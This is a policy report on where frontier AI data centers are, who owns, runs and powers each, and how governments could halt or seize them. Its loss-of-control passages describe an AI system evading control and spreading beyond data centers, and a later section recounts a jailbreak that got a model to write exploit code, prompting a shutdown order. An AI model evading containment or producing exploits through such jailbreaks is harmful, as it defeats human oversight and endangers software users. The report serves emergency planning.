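# Where frontier AI computing sits and who could seize or halt it in a crisis

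## Training clusters and the ways a government can stop or take one

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, in a small number of very large data centers. For each model they use a training cluster, a large group of AI chips that work together on one long computation. The chips may be in one data center or several linked ones. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model. Running a finished model for users is called serving, or "inference" in the technical literature.

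In an emergency, a government could order a training cluster to halt, cut its power, direct its computing capacity to the government's own purposes, or take the site. Which of these it could do depends on who owns the land, which government's law applies and where the electricity comes from. At least one government includes AI emergencies in its plans. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

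### What stands on the site

Most of the electricity and money go into racks, which are metal cabinets full of chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images and permits. Because chips differ, it measures capacity in H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's current estimate.

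Training depends heavily on the network that connects the racks. Each chip computes its own share, and then all the chips must pool their results before any can continue. NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* describes the main operation, "all-reduce", which combines data from every machine and sends the result back out. A slow network stalls the run, so someone who wanted only to stop training would not have to switch off every chip.

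The chips in a training cluster produce too much heat in too little space for air to cool them. Instead, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water, which releases it outdoors through large chillers or cooling towers. This equipment has to stand in the open, and a site cannot run without it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline.

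Training clusters often draw electricity from both the public grid and gas-fired plants on the site, with diesel generators in reserve. The plans for one data center that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 diesel generators, according to Epoch AI. To cut the power, a government would therefore have to shut down the on-site generation as well as disconnect the grid line.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive. One employee could therefore carry out the product of a cluster worth tens of billions of dollars, or send it over a network. Developers also save the unfinished weights at intervals during training, so that a crash does not waste the whole run.

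The developer often owns none of the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An official issuing an order has to know whether to send it to the developer, the building's operator, or both.

### Few places to train, many places to serve

A frontier training run needs a huge number of chips at once. xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, and the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Such a cluster needs a site with hundreds of megawatts of spare power. The site is hard to hide because construction takes thousands of workers and usually more than a year, and the cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

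Serving a model is less tied to one location than training it. The two-terabyte model above fits in the memory of a single rack, which can stand almost anywhere. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer, so users hardly notice the distance. A developer can spread its serving over dozens of sites in several countries and move it when a site fails.

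Serving one copy of a model takes little computing, but serving all users takes a lot. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computing to serve around a billion users and the other half for research and training. Training and serving often happen in the same buildings, so a government that closes a "training site" may also interrupt a good deal of serving.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites it followed held 44 percent of the world's AI computing in September 2026. The computing outside those sites is a bigger obstacle to stopping companies from serving models to users than to stopping the largest training runs, which need the largest sites. Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI computing at the end of 2025.

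A single training run can be spread across several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI and Google had already combined several data centers to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. One company coordinated each run, so a government could still stop it with one order to that company, but closing one building might not be enough. The same paper describes volunteers on different continents pooling their chips over the ordinary internet. In one such run, the machines synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and when a machine drops out, the others can reorganize and continue. If such a network had no central coordinator, a government would have nobody to serve with an order. The models these volunteer efforts had produced by mid-2025 were small and somewhat weak for their size, and Kryś and colleagues expect the big companies to stay ahead.

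### Five things a government might want

"Shutting down the AI" can mean several things, and a measure that accomplishes one may do nothing for the others.

A government may want to pause training, so that no stronger model appears for the time being, or to end serving, so that an existing model stops acting in the world. Both are forms of halt, in which the activity stops but ownership doesn't change. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, serving and post-training (the further tuning a model gets after its main run) as three separate capacities. It notes that measures against training lose much of their relevance if a dangerous model already exists.

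A third aim is sole custody of the weights. A government can get a copy easily enough with the developer's help, but making sure that nobody else has one is far harder, and inspecting a single site cannot prove it.

The fourth aim is to use the chips for military work or for research that the government thinks urgent. This aim conflicts with a halt because the power, cooling and network must keep working and skilled staff must stay on the job.

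The last aim is ownership. Nationalization gives a government lasting ownership or control of a company or its assets, whereas seizure gives it only temporary physical possession of a site. Ownership also costs more than the other aims. Epoch AI estimates that the typical capital cost is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. That pays only for the cluster, and the developer that holds the model weights and employs the staff may be a different company.

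Cutting power to a cluster can stop a training run without shutting down the developer's existing models, securing the new model's weights or giving the government use of the chips. Suppose a developer, Larch, is training a new model at a Nebraska cluster rented from an operator, Dunmore, and serving last year's model from thirty other sites, six of them abroad. Federal officials cut the cluster's grid line, gas supply and backup generators. Training stops at once, and Larch loses a few hours of work. Its customers notice no change because the other sites are still running. A copy of the half-trained weights is stored in another state, and an engineer who left last week has a second copy at home. The Army had hoped to borrow the chips but can't use them without power. Larch and Dunmore still own everything they owned before the shutdown.

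If the officials had sent marshals to occupy the building and left the power on, they would have had the chips but might have had nobody to run them. They still could not have reached the thirty other sites or the engineer's copy.

### Five kinds of emergency

Which aim matters depends on what has gone wrong.

*Loss of control* is the case in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. The urgent aim is to stop the system wherever it runs, including any copies the developer runs for its own staff, and to pause its training if that is still under way. Custody of the weights comes next and may decide the outcome. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into containment, which denies the system its data centers, networks and power, and "threat neutralization", which removes it permanently. If officials lift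 the containment before finding the dormant copies, they will have to contain the system again. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward while the system is confined to data centers, but they are unsure it is technically possible once the system has spread to personal computers.

*Theft of the weights* calls for custody, but usually the weights have already been copied by then. Securing the original does not retrieve the copy, and cutting the developer's power does not stop the thief from using it. The remaining option is to stop the thief from running the model. Kryś and colleagues observe that even someone with a freely available model needs specialized computing to run it at scale, typically in centralized clusters and at a price that most cannot pay. A thief who has to rent chips from a cloud company can therefore be cut off if the company cooperates, but a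 foreign state with its own clusters cannot be stopped this way.

In a case of *dangerous misuse*, where someone uses a model to run a large cyberattack or design a weapon, the aim is to stop serving the model, perhaps only to one customer, and training can continue. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four steps a provider can take: slow a user's access, suspend the customer, withdraw a version of the model, and, as a last resort, close the whole platform. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each document part of that sequence. None of these steps works on a model whose weights are already public.

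*War* reverses a government's usual preference for stopping a cluster. A government at war is likely to want to use the chips itself, keep the weights from the enemy and, above all, keep the sites running. In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and forced them offline. Kahn reports that the outages affected banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude, though it is not known whether the strikes affected that work. An Iranian news agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted because of such military use.

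The remaining emergency is a company that defies the state, either by refusing to stop or by refusing to help. If it refuses to stop, the government still wants whichever halt it ordered, and taking the site is a way to enforce it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an example of refusing to help. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company, Bloomberg reported in *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). That 1950 law lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate scarce goods and services. Anthropic would not drop its safeguards against surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon later labeled it a supply-chain risk, according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*. The Pentagon wanted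 to use the model on its own terms, which seizing a building full of rented chips would not have allowed. Taking the weights might have partly achieved this, and taking ownership of the company would have gone further, although employees can resign. Whether the Act covers a demand like the Pentagon's depends on exactly what the government asks for, Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

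### Who, how fast, and what is left running

Whether a legal power over a cluster would help in these emergencies depends on who may give the order, how fast it takes effect, and what keeps running afterwards.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) compares laws and standards by who can order a halt and what has to stop. Under some, only the organization running the system can decide to stop it. Several name the AI system as the thing to stop, which leaves open what happens to the building, the chips and the stored copies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and through what chain of command. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down the seizure of the country's steel mills, holding that a president needs authority from an act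 of Congress or from the Constitution. If the government takes private property for public use, including by eminent domain, the power to take property without the owner's consent, it must pay the owner "just compensation" under the Fifth Amendment (Congressional Research Service, *The Takings Clause of the Constitution*, 2023).

Chips stop within moments of losing power, but deciding to cut the power probably takes longer. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, so that no person has to make the decision. Against a system that works to evade control, he prefers deliberate escalation under prior authorization,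 which is slower and requires someone with the authority to be available. Acting too quickly is also risky, because a false alarm could shut down services that millions of people use.

Copies at other sites may keep running after a shutdown order, as Larch's did. A full power cut also stops any unrelated computing in the same building, such as a hospital's records or a bank's payments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore advises against housing AI chips with other important computing. It also describes a narrower step, unplugging only the AI servers while the rest of the building keeps its power. Cameras or inspectors could confirm that the operator had done this, but someone inside the building must be willing to do it and able to tell which racks hold the AI servers.

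## Where the largest clusters are and who owns, runs and powers each

An official who wants to stop or seize a training cluster first has to know that it exists and whom to call. The most detailed public list of AI data centers comes from Epoch AI, which tracked 99 of them in late November 2026. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings may not be networked together, so a single entry can include several clusters.

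The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates for ten leading sites, with computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Megawatts refer to "IT power", the electricity that the computing equipment alone can draw. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, and the local utility probably uses the larger total.

| Site | Operating | Planned in total | Chip owner (builder or landlord, if different) | User | Date of estimate |
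|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 1,475,000; 1,246 MW | 1,824,000; 1,531 MW in early 2027 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Aug. and Nov. 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000; 824 MW | No more planned | Oracle (Crusoe) | OpenAI | Nov. 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000; 1,037 MW | 1,746,000; 1,925 MW in early 2028 | Amazon | Anthropic | Oct. 2026 |
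| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | 770,000; 676 MW | 1,164,000; 1,022 MW in mid-2028 | Meta (QTS and Vantage for some buildings) | Meta | Nov. 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Fayetteville, Georgia | 769,000; 636 MW | No more planned | Microsoft (QTS) | Microsoft and OpenAI (both likely) | Nov. 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, Mount Pleasant | 446,000; 369 MW | 4,528,000; 2,263 MW in mid-2028 | Microsoft | Microsoft and OpenAI (both likely) | July 2026 |
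| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, China | 123,000; 221 MW | 388,000; 700 MW in late 2027 | ByteDance, a guess (VNET) | ByteDance, a guess | Oct. 2026 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China | 81,000; 170 MW | 141,000; 351 MW in early 2028 | Huawei | Unknown | Nov. 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | None confirmed | 2,021,000; 1,000 MW in early 2028 | G42 (likely) | OpenAI | Nov. 2026 |
| Hyperion, Richland Parish, Louisiana | None | About 3,700,000; 1,632 MW in 2028 | Meta | Meta | June and Nov. 2026 |

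Crusoe, QTS, Vantage and VNET build data centers and lease them out. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Cursor makes software for programmers.

Companies tend to announce the finished size of a site, which may be years away. Microsoft's Wisconsin site will be the largest in the table if completed, but Epoch AI estimates in *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* that it has about a tenth of that capacity today. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi are due in December 2026. The newest satellite image supporting that date, in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, is more than a year old, so an official should check before assuming that anything there is running.

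More power doesn't always mean more computing capacity. New Carlisle can draw a quarter more electricity than Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. The gap is wider in China. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, that site needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 at Abilene. Judging clusters by their electricity use would therefore overestimate the computing capacity of the Chinese ones.

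### Growth and geography

In August 2024 the largest known site, a Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has 18 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. Power has grown more slowly because each generation of chips does more computing per watt. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecast that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when bigger sites in Iowa and Louisiana would be nearing completion.

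Most of this capacity is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 75 percent in early 2025 and China's at 15 percent. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an American share of 70 percent. Both estimates come from Epoch AI. The American sites cluster in a few states. Epoch AI tracks 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. A handful of governors, utility commissions and federal district courts would therefore handle most of the emergency orders.

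These shares show where the chips are but little about who uses them. One of the largest sites outside the United States is a campus in Johor, Malaysia, run by a company called DayOne. Epoch AI estimated its size at about 280,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, more than twice that of Bayin Ulanqab. Epoch AI's June data list neither the owner of the chips nor the user. A government that wanted to stop work there would know the site's location and that DayOne runs it, but would have to ask DayOne who owns and uses the chips.

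### How outsiders find and measure a site

Epoch AI starts with news reports, company announcements and other databases, then looks for the data center in satellite images. Its *Methodology* distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse by rows of cooling units, a line of diesel generators along the walls and a nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

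Epoch AI estimates a data center's size mainly by counting its cooling fans. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, from which Epoch AI calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in the building's permit. Infrared drone footage can also show whether a building is operating. Part of Prometheus is housed in weatherproof tents. In August 2026 a drone filmed six of them and the gas plant that powers them. The roof vents of four tents glowed, and about 69 percent of the plant's capacity was running, so Epoch AI concluded that four tents were in operation. A government could use the same method to check from outside the fence whether an operator had obeyed an order to halt.

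The estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and some revisions have been larger. In June 2026 it estimated that Prometheus had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May, making it the world's largest site. By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gave 419,000 for the same month. The estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei site fell from about 130,000 in the June data to 32,000 a month later in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. In October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* also replaced VNET with ByteDance as the chip owner at Bayin Ulanqab and labeled the new entry speculative, so an order addressed to the listed chip owner in September could have gone to the wrong company.

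Some buildings are hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling units outside. New Carlisle follows that design, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, which had to rely on roofs, generators, permits and a remark by the head of Amazon's cloud business.

At the end of March 2026, Epoch AI's data covered about 26 percent of the world's AI computing, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By December 3, after Epoch AI had added many sites, the estimate was 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, so more than half of the total is probably still missing from the data. Much of the missing computing is likely to be in data centers under 100 megawatts, which are harder to find, and in those that opened before 2024, which Epoch AI mostly leaves out. Epoch AI believes it has captured most of the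 record-holding sites, which are the ones that matter for the largest training runs.

### Who could switch off what at Abilene

Stargate Abilene, in west Texas, has eight buildings, each holding about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or roughly 127,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle said on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the buildings to its customer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the other two as operating from November 1 only because they looked about as far along as earlier buildings had at the same stage, so a quarter of the site's listed capacity is inferred from photographs.

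The land belongs to Lancium, a Texas company that prepares sites with large grid connections for tenants. Lancium and Crusoe handle the power supply together, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Lancium may therefore control some of the breakers between the grid and the buildings, which a landlord ordinarily doesn't, but it has no access to the chips.

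Crusoe built the data center and runs the buildings. It financed them through a joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, with JPMorgan Chase as a lender. Crusoe could cut cooling or electricity to individual buildings, which would let a government shut down an eighth of the site at a time. Crusoe probably couldn't tell what each rack was computing. The investors and the bank can't switch off anything, but they have a financial claim on the property, so a government that wanted to take the site would have to consider them when working out whom to pay. They would also lose money if a long halt stopped the rent.

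Oracle owns the chips and rents them to OpenAI. It could block OpenAI's access or shut down the servers remotely while leaving the building's lights, pumps and network on. This makes Oracle the best company to call if OpenAI can't or won't act, or if the government wants the hardware intact. Oracle would want a written order, because cutting off its customer without one might breach the contract.

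OpenAI runs the training job. It could save the unfinished weights and end the run within minutes, and it is the only company here sure to know what the run was for and where else it has stored copies. If an order closed only Abilene, OpenAI could continue the work at another site.

The site gets its electricity from ten gas turbines next to the second building and from the Texas grid, through two substations, one of 200 megawatts and one of a gigawatt. To cut the power from outside, a government would have to deal with the grid operator, ERCOT, or the company that owns the line, and also with whoever supplies or runs the gas plant. Even then, the backup generators could keep part of the site running.

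Orders to halt the run should go to both OpenAI, which can stop it cleanly everywhere, and Oracle, which can enforce the stop at this site. Crusoe needs an order only if both fail or if the aim is to shut the buildings. Seizing the site would involve every party with a property interest, including Lancium and the joint venture.

OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site, and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the 900-megawatt plot next door, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). A shutdown order to Crusoe therefore has to specify which site it covers, because an order that names only "the Abilene data center" could one day shut down the wrong customer's computing.

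### The chain differs from site to site

OpenAI's other Stargate sites differ from Abilene in who owns and powers them. Of the seven in the United States, Oracle will own the hardware at five and SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, at two. Vantage is building the one in Shackelford County, across the county line from Abilene, to run entirely on its own gas plant, so a grid operator could not cut its power. At the Michigan site, one utility, DTE Energy, will supply all the power, so a single call to it might be enough to halt the site. *OpenAI Stargate* lists at least three of the seven as running wholly or partly on on-site gas, a choice made largely because of the long wait for a grid connection. Across the industry, Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that would serve data centers directly.

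SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 and runs the site itself, but its gas turbines are across the Tennessee border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the company may have put them there to get approval faster. Tennessee regulators who wanted to shut the turbines down would have to ask their counterparts in Mississippi.

At Prometheus, Meta owns and uses the chips but owns only some of the buildings. QTS and Vantage own others. The tents are grouped in sets of six, and each set has its own gas plant. The site stretches the full length of a business park, and *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes a Google campus directly across the road. Marshals or utility crews sent there would need building numbers and a map. Both companies' sites are in AEP Ohio's utility territory.

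TensorFeed, a website that tracks AI construction, names the investment firm Blue Owl and the utility Entergy as Meta's partners in the Hyperion project in Louisiana. Blue Owl owns 80 percent of the joint venture that holds the site, and Meta owns 20 percent. If the government took the land and buildings, most of the compensation would go to Blue Owl, which has no part in training the model. In Abu Dhabi, G42's subsidiary Khazna is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The *OpenAI* entry in Baxtel, an industry directory, lists OpenAI and Oracle as operating the site on land they lease from G42. The US government could therefore direct an order to an American company, although a foreign company owns the land and probably the chips.

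### Linked sites and shared sites

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that directly connects the company's Fairwater sites, so that chips in different states can train the same model. The two sites are about 700 miles apart, which gives Microsoft access to more power sources than one region can offer, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Together they have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than any single site except Colossus 2.

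If Georgia closed the Atlanta site during a joint run, training would stall, but engineers could restart it from the last saved copy using only the Wisconsin site, which has 37 percent of the combined capacity. The run would take nearly three times as long, but Georgia officials would have no authority to stop it in Wisconsin. Microsoft plans to connect more sites, which would make the loss of any one matter less. A halt order for a linked run should therefore name the run and the companies in charge of it, and cover every site they might move it to.

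At a shared site, an order to halt one company's computing could also stop another's. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely users of the Atlanta site, but Herrera (2025) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that France's Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI would use it too. If officials cut the power to stop an OpenAI model, they might also stop Mistral's work and would have to explain this to the French government. Nobody outside these companies knows which buildings or racks each of them has. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that a data center may be running many jobs at once or be split among several users.

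Epoch AI's June data lists Anthropic as a user of at least six sites: three that Amazon equips, both Colossus sites, and one in New York State whose chips belong to the cloud company Fluidstack. To stop Anthropic without its cooperation, a government would need three chip owners to act at about the same time. One of them, SpaceXAI, competes directly with Anthropic and shares Colossus 2 with it.

### What official records contain

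Governments already hold a good deal of information about these sites, but they collected it for other purposes. Local authorities issue air permits because generators and turbines pollute. A permit application typically gives the address, the facility's owner, and the number and size of the engines, sometimes with blueprints. It doesn't have to state how many AI chips the building will hold or who will use them. Plans change after filing, and some local governments don't put their permits online.

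Grid companies and utility regulators know the expected load, often years ahead. MISO, which manages the grid across much of the Midwest, was planning for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft demand in Mount Pleasant in 2026, while Epoch AI could find only 369 megawatts in operation. These records are useful to anyone who wants to cut the power, but they don't name the tenants, and they may not include a site that generates all its own electricity.

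Securities filings can be more precise. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that its first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and drew 210 megawatts. A company that stays private does not have to publish such a filing.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of any very large cluster. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. Every operating site in the table would exceed it. The order didn't require a list of tenants, and because it counted each data center separately, a run across linked sites would have appeared as unrelated entries. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the department's rule for regular reports was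 still a proposal.

The European Union requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. The rule covers far smaller sites than the American order did, but the reports are about efficiency and leave out who trains which models. China releases national totals without the locations of individual sites. Tao cites an official figure of 788 exaflops (788 billion billion operations per second) for June 2025, or roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents.

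American officials may know even less about who uses computing abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't tell how Chinese companies use their available computing unless it adopts something like a "know your customer" rule, which requires sellers to verify and record who is buying. Cloud companies already keep part of that record for billing. In an emergency, the quickest way to learn who is using the chips in a building is probably to ask their owner, so it would help a government to have the owner's phone number and a contact who answers at night beforehand.

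## Ordering the developer or operator to stop

Once officials know whom to call, the quickest way to stop a model is to order the company that runs it to do so. A developer can end a training run or withdraw a model remotely at every site it rents. The order works in much the same way whether the chips are in Ohio or Abu Dhabi, as long as the company still controls the system and answers to the government giving the order.

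Congress has never given the US government a general power to order an AI developer or operator to stop. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export laws to issue such an order.

### The shutdown of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organizations for defensive security work.

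On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computing to it, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and had written code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

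Officials tried for hours early on Friday to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable, and failed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that it didn't describe. The written order came at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the letter instead. If the deadline ran from the call, Anthropic let it pass with the models running. If it ran from the letter, the company may have overrun by about three hours. The time from letter to shutdown is probably the figure to plan with. It was under five hours on a Friday evening, for a company that disagreed with the order but obeyed it.

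The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but never one this broad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person "wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that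 person's home country.

The letter did not bar Americans from using either model. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as the company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore cut off everyone's access to both models, while its older models kept running. Customers who reached Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access, although the letter was addressed only to Anthropic.

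The two sides still disagree about whether the danger was real. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he also explained that such letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, and this is one reason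 the department could act within a day of Amazon's call.

The shutdown ended in stages, after daily talks. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and users regained access to Fable the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also committed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *When the Models Move Faster Than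 the Rules* (2026), notes that he gave no criteria for doing so.

### Could an export letter stop a training run?

An export letter could not directly stop an ordinary domestic training run. The June letter named two finished models and left Anthropic free to train others. If only American citizens and permanent residents work on a run in Texas, and the weights stay there, nothing has been exported under the regulations.

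An export-control letter could still slow a training run by taking people off it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), considers model weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. A control on them would bar employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents from working with them, so a letter covering unfinished weights could immediately remove many of a developer's researchers. Rozenshtein warns that these may be the people needed to fix the problem, which in a loss of control would mean containing the system.

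The letter would be more useful against a run that crosses a border. Copying weights to a data center abroad is an export in the ordinary sense, so a license requirement could stop an American developer from moving a run overseas or linking a domestic cluster to a foreign one. (Licenses for the chips are a separate way to control foreign clusters.)

Even for serving, the legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses a model over the internet never sees its weights or code. The export-control bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The Commerce Department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by "distillation", which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The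 essay finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work backward from that to the original code. Lutnick also justified a rule covering every foreigner by citing a regulation about military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, including Russia and China.

These doubts matter less because a court is unlikely to resolve them quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a company would have to argue that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the controls ended a week later. Anthropic complied and negotiated. A company that faces criminal penalties will probably obey first, so even a legally weak letter is likely to work for the first few days of an emergency.

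Rozenshtein mainly criticizes the power for having no governing standard. He thinks the legal theory is at least plausible, but calls the result "a standardless export letter" that rested on contested facts and personality conflicts. Lutnick explained how to apply for a license but not why the models needed one. No published rule defines how dangerous a model must be to justify an order, what evidence the government needs or what a company must do to get the order lifted. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set the standards and the process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

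Five senators asked the administration much the same questions in August. Kessler had already told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The lack of a standard lets the department act fast against a danger nobody predicted. But it also leaves the next developer unable to tell what would trigger a letter, and the official who signs one has no agreed test for defending the decision afterwards.

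### Emergency economic powers and the tariff ruling

The president has a broader power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president can then block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Willfully violating an IEEPA order is a crime.

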